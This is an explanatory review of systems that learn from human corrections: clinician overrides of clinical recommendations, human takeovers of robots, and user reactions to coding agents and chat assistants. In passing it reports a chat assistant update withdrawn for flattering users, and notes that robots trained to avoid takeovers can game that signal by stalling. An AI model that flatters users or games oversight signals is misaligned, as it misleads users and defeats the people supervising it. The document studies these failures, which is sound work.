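For each recommendation, the system would store the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action the clinician took, who the clinician was, how the clinic gets paid, and what happened to the patient weeks or months later. The clinician can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. Modifications and rejections are both overrides, but a modification is more informative. A clinician who changes a dose from 10 mg to 5 mg probably agrees with the choice of drug, whereas a rejection alone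 doesn't show what the clinician would have preferred, so the record has to include the action taken.

The payment contract matters because a clinic that charges for each visit earns money from a referral, while a clinic paid for patients' results may lose money from the delay it causes. The same override could therefore reflect the clinic's finances or a clinician's doubts, depending on where it was made.

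Singh and colleagues expect a clinician with 200 long-term patients to get 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would produce at least half a million records in six months. They call these figures illustrative and count the volume as a strength. But each clinician would get about 100 recommendations per working day, and at that pace many responses could become as automatic as doctors' dismissals of drug alerts.

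### Five types of override

The system would sort overrides by cause, because each cause calls for a different correction.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Has private information | The patient admits to not taking their medicines | The description of the patient, by adding the missing fact |
| Judgment | Has the same facts but disagrees | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The reward model |
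| Workflow | Agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the clinic |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

The system could also respond to a capability override by offering help. Next time, it might show the nurse practitioner that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range and provide a schedule for follow-up tests. This part of the proposal could be useful even if the system never learned from the overrides.

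The list does not include prejudice or mistakes by skilled clinicians. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that if a highly rated clinician overrides a recommendation for a minority patient without a medical reason, the system could learn to treat minority patients differently. Their design has no safeguard against this yet.

A classifier would estimate the probability of each type from what the clinician did instead, how the clinician had responded before, what highly rated colleagues did in similar cases, and any reason the clinician picked from a menu. This information may not be enough to tell the types apart. For example, a nurse practitioner who refers every heart failure patient because the clinic requires it produces the same data as one who refers them all for lack of confidence.

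### From overrides to a reward model

To turn choices into scores, Singh and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons between two options. It gives each action a value, R, and assumes that people usually choose the action with the higher value, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation is

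P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R of the alternative − R of the recommendation))).

The number β describes how reliably the clinician picks the better action. Suppose the alternative is better by 1 unit. A clinician with a β of 0 chooses it 50% of the time, compared with 73% for a β of 1 and 95% for a β of 3. Training finds the values that make the recorded choices most likely.

Developers commonly use one β for everybody. Singh and colleagues let it rise with a clinician's capability, a score from 0 to 1 for each area of medicine:

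β = b0 + b1 × capability.

Here b0 is the weight every clinician gets, and b1 sets how much more a capable one gets. The researchers believe they are the first to separate competence from preference when learning a reward model, but parts of the idea are older. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) had already used the same formula with a β that varied by teacher and by question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several other studies that give each annotator a reliability score. In medicine, *Who Said What* (2017) describes a classifier for diabetic eye disease that learned a separate weight for each doctor who labelled the images.

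Nobody knows the clinicians' true capability, so the system would estimate it by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed, and give each clinician a capability score according to how well the model predicts that clinician's choices.
2. Hold the capability scores fixed, and refit the reward model with more weight on the choices of high-scoring clinicians.

The system would repeat these steps as records came in, updating its estimates of doctors' capability weekly and the reward model monthly. For the first four to eight weeks, it would base its recommendations on medical guidelines and weight all overrides equally. It would first estimate doctors' capability from their credentials, specialty and years of experience.

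### Suppression bias

Suppose a system correctly advises 50 clinicians to start the heart drug. Thirty-five have little experience treating heart failure and refer the patient to a cardiologist. The other 15 know how to use the drug and start it. If the system learned naively from these decisions, it would favor referral because most clinicians chose it, and would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It is most likely with treatments that are hard to start, where advice could do the most good.

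A simplified weighted vote can illustrate how much extra weight the skilled clinicians would need. Singh and colleagues give the inexperienced group a capability of about 0.2. Assume that the skilled group has a capability of 0.9, and that each clinician's vote counts for b0 + b1 × capability. The 15 prevail if

15 × (b0 + 0.9 × b1) > 35 × (b0 + 0.2 × b1),

which means that b1 has to be more than about 3.1 times b0.

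| b0 | b1 | Votes for referral (35 clinicians) | Votes for the drug (15 clinicians) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35 | 15 | Drug suppressed |
| 1 | 2 | 49 | 42 | Drug suppressed |
| 1 | 5 | 70 | 82.5 | Drug kept |

So giving skilled clinicians twice the weight of the others, as in the middle row, is not enough. The threshold depends on the method. Singh and colleagues' equations appear to use the weight both inside the preference formula and as a multiplier on each record. In that version, b1 would only have to exceed about 0.9 times b0. They don't propose values for either number.

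The preference formula also fits this example badly. If the drug is the better choice, the formula puts the chance of rejecting it below 50% for any clinician with a positive β, however unskilled. Yet in another of Singh and colleagues' examples, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners reject the drug, compared with 15% of experienced internists. Those nurse practitioners are avoiding the drug rather than choosing at random. Giving their overrides a low weight reduces their influence, but each one still counts as evidence against the drug.

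The design therefore depends on the classifier to identify these as capability overrides and reduce their influence further. But the classifier uses the reward model and the capability scores, which both depend on the classifier. Singh and colleagues say they have not shown that the three would converge.

Another kind of model could represent avoidance directly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate a table for each annotator that shows, for each correct answer, how often the person gives each possible answer. For overrides, the table could describe a nurse practitioner who refers 80% of the patients who should get the drug.

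### How a skilled clinician can get a low score

Suppose the recommendation is right for 75 of 100 patients. The other 25 have a problem that they mention only when asked. One clinician asks every patient and overrides the recommendation for exactly those 25. Another asks none of them and accepts the recommendation for 95 of the 100.

The system has no record of the problem, so it predicts that both clinicians will accept every time. This is right for 75% of the careful clinician's choices and 95% of the careless one's. If those shares were used as their capability scores, with b0 at 1 and b1 at 5, the careful clinician would get a weight of 4.75 and the careless one 5.75.

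Singh and colleagues recognize that some clinicians may respond carelessly. To address this, they would look for clinicians whose responses hardly vary and include patients' outcomes among the inputs to the capability model. But they concede that until enough outcomes are available, thoughtless acceptances would count as much as considered ones and push the system towards whatever it already recommends.

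The proposal covers the careful clinician in less detail. It attributes the overrides that a correct reward model can't explain mainly to a lack of capability. That would be true only if the system had all the relevant facts. Otherwise, some of the unexplained overrides would be context overrides, which are the ones the system can learn the most from.

Clinicians might also change their behaviour to improve their scores. The proposal includes a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's capability is low. A clinician who knows that disagreement can lower the score has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model who is penalised for going against advice. An unsure nurse practitioner would also have a reason to avoid choosing "not comfortable initiating" from the menu, although that answer would help the system most.

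#### When the majority is wrong

The alternation can also make the system more confident in a majority's mistake. In the example of the 50 clinicians, the system begins with equal weights, so the reward model follows the 35 who refer the patient and predicts referral. In the next step, the system rates those 35 as capable because they match the prediction, and rates the 15 who started the right treatment as incompetent. Each further round strengthens the error. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) makes the same point about most methods for combining people's answers, which tend to reinforce the majority and so fail when it is wrong.

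Better starting guesses could prevent this if credentials and experience are good signs of skill. They may be for starting patients on a heart drug, which people learn by doing. But they weren't good signs of the bail judges' skill, and several hundred decisions per judge didn't reliably reveal it either.

### Tests of weighting by expertise

Other researchers have tested related methods on labelled text. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on labels from annotators of varying quality. Their method learns an expertise score for each annotator during training and treats each label as a mixture of the model's own answer and a random guess:

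probability of a label = expertise × model's probability + (1 − expertise) / number of options.

In one simulation, three annotators answered the same four-option questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Dawid and Skene's well-known 1979 method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each annotator's errors. A model trained on the method's answers scored 19.4%, worse than guessing, because it had treated the two bad annotators as reliable. Training on every label, unweighted, gave 44.9%, and REALM gave 56.6%.

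In REALM's test on two-option questions, the bad annotators gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong, but the model still reached 64.8% accuracy. The labels alone could not have shown which annotators to trust, so the language model's existing knowledge of the subject probably helped. A clinical system that started from good guidelines might have the same protection, but if it relied heavily on them, it would also be slower to learn from clinicians who had rightly noticed that a guideline was wrong.

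REALM also did well with real annotators. When each comment had only one label, it scored 92.4% at spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, compared with 84.7% for unweighted training. Having one label per comment resembles a clinic, where usually only one person responds to each recommendation. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had built the pool from the 150 best and 150 worst annotators, which gave the method an unusually wide range of skill to work with. When trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions in text, weighting made almost no difference.

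Expertise was hardest to measure when there were only two options, as when a clinician either accepts or rejects a recommendation. In the two-option simulation with one good annotator, that annotator received an expertise score of only 0.28 out of 1. The scores still ranked the annotators correctly, so they could show whom to trust more, but not by how much.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on preferences between chatbot answers, which are closer to override data. Most gains were modest. For example, one model's win rate against a reference model on difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Some gains were much larger, mostly where ordinary training had gone badly, and a few results got slightly worse. Annotators who had labelled only a few examples got unreliable scores. The same could happen in a clinic, because Singh and colleagues want each clinician to have a separate score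 for each area of medicine, and want those scores to change over time.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman show how much a system can gain from knowing its teachers' expertise. They trained a simulated walking robot on comparisons by four artificial teachers with different specialities. The robot's average score was 259 when the system chose teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the teacher with the most expertise on the question. But the researchers had set the expertise themselves, so the system never had to estimate it.

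#### Do doctors differ enough?

Weighting helps only if some doctors are consistently better than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met medical criteria. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% came from the individual case and other differences.

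This suggests that weighting by doctor might achieve little, but the 2.4% measures how much doctors differ in their overall tendency to say yes, which is not a direct measure of skill. Two doctors who each approve 77% of answers would look identical by this measure, even if one approved the right answers and the other approved answers at random. Rating a chatbot's answer is also a different skill from deciding whether to start a drug.

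Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself made no difference. Missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement, but developers can fix it. When a doctor overrides a recommendation, asking for the missing fact could be more useful than deciding how much to trust that doctor.

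### Checking the system against patients' outcomes

Singh and colleagues recognize that a system trained on clinicians' choices, weighted by its own estimates of those clinicians' ability, could become internally consistent but wrong. They would therefore keep patients' outcomes out of the main training objective and use them as a separate test. If the actions the reward model scores highly are associated with worse outcomes in held-out cases, the developer would reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

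This test can reject a good model if clinicians treat sicker patients differently. Suppose the heart drug reduces the risk of a hospital stay from 20% to 15% for patients with mild illness and from 40% to 30% for those with severe illness. Suppose also that clinicians start the drug at once for most patients with severe illness and refer most of those with mild illness.

| | Mild illness | Severe illness | All patients |
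|---|---|---|---|
| Drug started | 3 of 20 admitted | 24 of 80 admitted | 27% admitted |
| Patient referred | 16 of 80 admitted | 8 of 20 admitted | 24% admitted |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who got it went to hospital more often because more of them were severely ill. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that the overrides were right.

Singh and colleagues say the test therefore needs causal inference, the statistical methods for estimating what an action caused. For example, a developer could compare patients with similar records who got different treatments. In the table, comparing patients within each column gives the right answer, but a developer can do this only if the record includes severity. Context overrides always involve facts missing from the record, so their outcomes are especially hard to interpret.

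Some outcomes will also be missing from the data because patients get care elsewhere or change insurers, and a slow loss of strength may never be recorded. Singh and colleagues concede that hospital stays and deaths are the easiest outcomes to observe, while gradual decline, which the system is meant to prevent, is among the hardest.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) checked clinicians' disagreements against an outcome, which is rarely done. Their hospital system used a model that flagged patients at high risk of dying so that doctors could discuss goals of care with them. Doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they responded to. The researchers compared two ways of narrowing down the flagged patients: keeping only those for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and raising the model's cutoff from 25% to 50%. Both scored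 about 0.55 to 0.57 at predicting death within 30 days, where guessing would score 0.5.

The doctors' responses thus added little beyond what a higher cutoff would have provided, although keeping the patients whose alerts they agreed with did identify more of those who later died. Those deaths were not fully independent of the doctors. When doctors agreed with an alert, patients more often moved to palliative care or changed their resuscitation instructions, and either could affect whether they died within the month.

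#### When the best clinicians share a mistake

Weighting by capability can make a shared mistake worse. If the highest-rated clinicians all trained in the same region and learned the same outdated habit, the system will adopt that habit faster than it would with equal weights. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and recommend comparing the reward model with guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes.

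Experts' preferences can be a poor guide to safety, even when the group is large and varied. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* analyses 18,685 comparisons of medical chatbots' answers by 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians' separate safety ratings showed that models they often preferred could still have substantial rates of safety problems. A reward model trained only on the preferences would have missed these problems.

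### Recommendations that disappear

Dropping a recommendation raises the same problem as silencing a drug alert. If it was a mistake, the record will contain no new evidence to show that. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem and admit that their design does not automatically prevent it.

In the paper's example, an organization has trained its clinicians to send fewer patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, and the system learns that referrals are undesirable and stops suggesting them. Some patients who needed a cardiologist then get worse, but their decline looks like the ordinary course of the disease. The system appears to be working well by the usual measures, because the override rate is low, the reward model is consistent with the clinicians' choices, and the capability scores have settled.

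Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back some of the dropped recommendations. This may produce very little evidence if clinicians' habits have not changed. Suppose 50 patients a year need a referral to a cardiologist, the system shows the recommendation for a random 10% of them, and clinicians reject it nine times out of ten. Five patients a year would get the recommendation, and on average only one every two years would see a cardiologist because of it. The developer would wait decades for enough outcomes to show that the referrals had helped.

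Singh and colleagues also suggest an audit against guidelines. This would be much quicker, because a cardiologist could use the charts to identify which patients needed a referral, without waiting for the clinicians to change their minds.

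## Robots that learn when a person takes over

Taking over a robot or vehicle while it acts is called an intervention. The person usually sees the result within seconds, whereas it may take months to learn whether a doctor's override of a clinical system helped. Researchers have used interventions to teach robots to insert pegs, unbutton shirts and pour from a test tube. The main difficulty is that people often take over late and correct the robot clumsily. Some methods that worked well with simulated supervisors failed with real people.

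### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to train a robot, called behavioural cloning, is to record a person doing the task and have the robot learn to predict what the person would do next. The robot does well while it stays close to the person's path. Once a small error takes it off that path, it has no examples to follow, so it is likely to make more errors and drift further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can build up. If a robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of the person's usual path, it can make up to T² × ε mistakes in a task of T steps. For example, if a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step, and every step after a slip is also wrong, it will average about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in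 a 200-step task. If it could recover at once, it would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

More demonstrations may not help a robot learn. Ross and colleagues trained a controller for a kart-racing game on a person's laps of a track floating in space. The kart kept falling off however many laps the controller learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to get back from the edge.

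Their solution, called DAgger, is to let the learner drive and ask the expert for the right action in each situation the learner gets into. The developer adds these answers to the earlier examples, retrains the learner and repeats the process. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

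### Three lessons from one takeover

In DAgger, the expert gives the correct action for every situation the robot encounters, whereas a supervisor who intervenes acts only when something seems wrong. Researchers have used interventions in three main ways: training the robot to copy the correction, treating periods without intervention as mild approval, and penalizing whatever the robot did just before the takeover.

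Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork in a corridor. Both branches lead to its destination, but the left one passes an open staircase. The table shows what each method would record from one trip.

| What happens | Copying the correction | Undisturbed time as approval | Takeover as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot drives to the fork | Nothing | Good enough | 0 |
| 2. The robot turns left | Nothing | Bad | 0 |
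| 3. The robot rolls towards the stairs | Nothing | Bad | −1 |
| 4. The supervisor takes over and brakes | Copy this | Copy this | 0 |
| 5. The supervisor steers around the stairs | Copy this | Copy this | 0 |

#### Copying the correction

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts DAgger for human experts. In the original method, a person may turn the steering wheel while the learner is controlling the car. People steer partly by feeling how the car responds, so they may overcorrect when it doesn't follow their steering. In the human-gated version, the person watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps full control until it is safe again. The learner trains on the person's actions during these takeovers and on the initial demonstrations.

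Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned controller had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger controller had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated controller did neither. They acknowledge that the test was too short to be conclusive, but the human-gated method also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

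The delivery robot would learn from the trip in the table to brake near the stairs and steer around them. It would not learn to turn right at the fork, because nobody corrected its turn there, so it might approach the stairs on every trip. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that a robot can copy every recovery perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for one.

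#### Treating undisturbed time as approval

Spencer and colleagues had proposed an alternative in their 2020 paper *Learning from Interventions*. Their method assigns a penalty to every action. Training pushes the penalty below a threshold for actions the supervisor left alone, and above it for the robot's last few actions before a takeover. It also makes the penalty for the supervisor's action lower than the penalties for the alternatives at that moment.

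The result depends on how many actions the developer marks as bad. In the table, the developer marks two, so the robot learns that turning left was a mistake. If the developer marked only one, the left turn would count as good enough.

The researchers trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner, using the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres of travel. Behavioural cloning never produced a controller that reliably avoided collisions, even with 24 full demonstrations. The new method needed 311 steps of human control, while copying only the corrections needed 223. But the car that only copied corrections weaved because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, whereas the car trained with the new method steered almost as smoothly as a person.

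Undisturbed time is the robot's version of an acceptance and is just as ambiguous, since the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere.

#### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. The action just before a supervisor takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. The robot can learn from a takeover even if the supervisor's correction is poor. For example, a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown that something went wrong earlier, even if braking hard is a poor way to drive.

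The penalty reaches earlier actions because the robot values each action by what follows it:

value of an action = its reward + 0.9 × value of the next action.

The 0.9 is a typical discount for later rewards. If the left corridor always leads to a takeover at the next step, turning left is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Turning right is worth 0 if the supervisor leaves the robot alone. The robot therefore learns to turn right, but only after trying that corridor.

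RLIF trained a real robot arm, under a person's supervision, to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### Poor corrections at the right moment

Luo and colleagues used simulated supervisors to vary the quality of the corrections. The table gives some of their results, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. "Well-timed" supervisors nearly always took over when their own action would be clearly better than the robot's, and rarely took over in other cases.

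| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Copying corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

A supervisor who could barely walk taught the robot to walk as well as the reference expert, as long as the takeovers came at the right moments. When the same supervisor took over at random, the robot learned almost nothing. Copying the supervisor is more limited by the supervisor's skill, though it can work well when a good supervisor is in control most of the time. In one version of the walking test, copying scored 113 when the best supervisor took over at random 85% of the time.

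These results depend on the generous assumption that a supervisor who performs the task badly can still tell almost perfectly when to step in. People can often recognize a mistake they couldn't fix, but the simulated supervisors also knew whether their own clumsy correction would help.

### How people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Participants tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to one bad action. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times.

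To measure the quality of the corrections, the researchers trained a highly skilled controller and used it to estimate how long the robot would need to finish after any action. The robot would need about three times as long after a typical human correction as after the best action, and about twice as long after an action from an ordinary demonstration. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

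Four people then supervised robots that learned by six different methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, while copying the corrections worked to some extent. This doesn't contradict the peg result, which came from one expert operator on a different task. RLIF could be expected to struggle with these supervisors because it penalizes the action just before a takeover, and that action was often no worse than the others.

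#### Using corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL for imperfect corrections. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for the actions a person took during a takeover. The bonus encourages it to try similar actions, but it can abandon them if they don't help with the task.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus like this would spread to earlier actions, just as RLIF's penalty does, and the delivery robot would learn to turn left because doing so leads to a rescue. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The robot chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus, but uses the one without it to calculate the value of what comes next, so the bonus doesn't spread to the actions that led to the correction. When the researchers removed this separation, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

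They also varied the supervisor's skill. When a near-perfect controller made the corrections, most methods, including copying, succeeded. With the weakest supervisors, who completed only about half of the tasks themselves, Q-OIL did worse than before but had its largest lead over the other methods.

### Recent results on real robots

On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of other methods at putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. It also needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training.

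Teegavarapu and colleagues then used Q-OIL to improve a two-armed robot that already had a large pretrained model. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combined copying and reinforcement learning but gave no bonus.

| Task | Method | Completed | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 attempts | 18.1% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Without the bonus | 0% of 30 attempts | 25.2% |
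| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 attempts | 10.7% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Without the bonus | 30% of 10 attempts | 23.8% |

The difference on the bottle task is too large to be due to chance in the test attempts, though another round of training might have given a different result. The difference on the pouring task could be due to chance, with only 10 attempts each.

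Other teams have tried longer household and workplace tasks. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot that learned from human interventions and its own practice to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The training more than doubled the robot's output on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved its failures. These gains can't all be attributed to the interventions, because the robot also learned from feedback on its unaided attempts.

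*UniIntervene* (2026) compares a new system with HIL-SERL on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer's memory module. HIL-SERL, a widely used system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds people's interventions to the experience from which a robot learns. The new system's average success was 8.6% higher, and it needed 57% less human intervention.

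These tasks are much better suited to learning from people than bail or medicine. The supervisor can often see a failure coming, and the robot can repeat the task hundreds of times from nearly the same starting point. A takeover hides what the robot would have done next, which is a form of the selective labels problem. But researchers can find out by letting the robot continue alone, because a dropped pen does almost no harm, whereas the same test on a public road could kill someone. They can also test the finished robot without a supervisor, so its score doesn't depend on the judgment of the person who trained it.

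### Takeovers at the wrong time

When a person takes over late, the robot mostly learns how to recover, as in the example of the delivery robot at the stairs. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid robot that learned by copying corrections from an automated expert. With the same amount of data, the robot's average reward was 4,165 when the expert reacted quickly and 3,343 when it reacted late.

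Human supervisors often react late. In the data behind *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many people corrected the robot only near the end of its movement. Zhu and colleagues found that their human supervisors were sometimes too slow, and sometimes waited to see whether the simulated car would recover by itself.

A late takeover is especially harmful if the robot takes a lack of intervention as approval, because it then counts the mistakes that led to the takeover as approved. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of marking the bad steps for Spencer and colleagues' method, but every run on a simulated highway ended in a crash or off the road. Copying the supervisor's corrections failed in 85% of runs.

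Zhu and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 34% by asking the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that nobody could prevent. A stretch of driving that makes an inattentive supervisor step in is probably worse than one that a supervisor who is at least as attentive leaves alone. Their method turns such comparisons into preference pairs and learns from them how bad each action is. When they replaced the supervisor's ratings with rough guesses, the failure rate rose to 58%. Some of the improvement came from extra unsupervised runs, and without those runs the failure rate was 50%.

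#### Taking over too soon

An early takeover can waste the supervisor's time on things the robot already does well. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that could open a drawer but had trouble grasping an object at an unfamiliar angle. An automated expert took over at one of six fixed times, and the researchers trained the robot on the same number of expert actions for each takeover time. After training, the robot's success rate was 42% when the expert had taken over at the start and 78% when it had taken over at step 80.

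They also simulated a supervisor who waits for signs of failure before intervening. In 12 of 15 comparisons, training on that supervisor's corrections worked worse than training on the same amount of data from complete demonstrations.

In Zhao and colleagues' own method, the robot asks for help when its internal signals look unusual, and it learns from the correction whether it asked at the right time. It asks earlier next time if the expert begins by undoing its last movement, and later if the expert does what the robot was about to do anyway. The method did better than human-gated takeovers when a real robot plugged in a cable, but the team reported selected runs of 30 trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

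#### Different supervisors

The right moment to take over also depends on who is watching. *MILE* (2025) models the decision as depending on what the person expects the robot to do next, how bad the result could be and how much effort taking over requires. For example, two people may watch the same arm move towards a glass jar, and only the one who has never seen it stop in time will take over.

Supervisors can also disagree about how to do the task. One may grasp an object from the left and another from the right, and a robot that copies both may aim for the middle. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that even a single person's corrections often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, although both strategies worked.

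Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistent supervision in a driving game, using a simulated supervisor that judged similar-looking scenes very differently. Robots that learned from its interventions improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. In a separate test, a supervisor who stepped in too readily slowed learning by preventing mistakes the robot could have learned from, and one who hardly ever stepped in taught it very little.

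The handover itself can cause problems on more complex robots. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoids, cites work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump and its performance worsen afterwards.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task better

A robot trained only to avoid interventions has no incentive to finish its task unless the supervisor also intervenes when it stalls. If the supervisor intervenes only when there is danger, the delivery robot can get a perfect score by parking in the corridor. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study would probably have prevented this, because they took over when progress stalled, but a distracted supervisor might not notice that the robot had stopped.

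Even an attentive supervisor lets some mediocre actions pass, and the small losses at each step can add up over a long task. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far a robot trained with RLIF can fall short of the best possible performance. The limit is higher for a more tolerant supervisor, one who steps in only when the robot's action is much worse than their own.

A falling takeover rate is therefore no better a measure of success than a falling override rate. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated intersection, crashes and other failures occurred in 45% of runs when the car learned by copying corrections and 40% when it used their method. The car completed its left turn in about half of the runs with either method, partly because blocked roads made some turns impossible. The reduction in crashes is valuable, but a developer who counted only failures would wrongly conclude that the car had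 become better at turning left.

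## Coding agents and chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Companies now train coding tools and chat assistants on users' reactions, sometimes within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports modest gains from this. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to ChatGPT, trained partly on users' ratings, because it flattered people and encouraged them in bad decisions. A robot's supervisor can usually see that the robot has dropped a pen, but users often can't see faults in the code or answers they accept. Training can therefore raise acceptance by making faults harder to notice as well as by removing them.

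### What each reaction can show

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, run commands and change code on a user's computer. It asks permission before some of these actions, and users can stop it at any time. The table lists the main reactions that developers of coding agents and chat assistants can record.

| Reaction | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The user let it go ahead | Whether the user read the request |
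| Refusing an action | The user did not want the agent to do it then | Whether the user objected to the action or to the whole plan |
| Interrupting | The user wanted the agent to stop | Whether the agent had made a mistake |
| Editing or undoing output | What the user changed | Why, and whether the rest is correct |
| Accepting a suggestion | It looked useful at that moment | Whether it works |
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | Whether it was true, and what people who gave no rating thought |

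Users may even refuse an action they agree with. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. When the agent proposes deleting something, one interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. The log would show a refusal, although the user agreed with the deletion.

Acceptance of a code suggestion depends partly on when it appears. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without a delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to the developer's behaviour. These conditions were tested one after another, so other things may have changed too. Still, anyone who saw only the acceptance rates might have thought the model had become three times as good. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*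 (2026), acceptance also varied with the developer's habits and editor version.

### How often users approve and interrupt

The largest study of how people supervise a coding agent is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its own agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

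Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it, so a developer can't treat every interruption as a correction. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The 32% includes both private information and corrections of the agent's mistakes, which a developer would need to treat differently.

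#### Approvals that mean very little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so users could approve 97% of prompts without being careless. A test with 1,053 paid testers had a more worrying result. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

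The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. Still, the decline over a session resembles alert fatigue in doctors.
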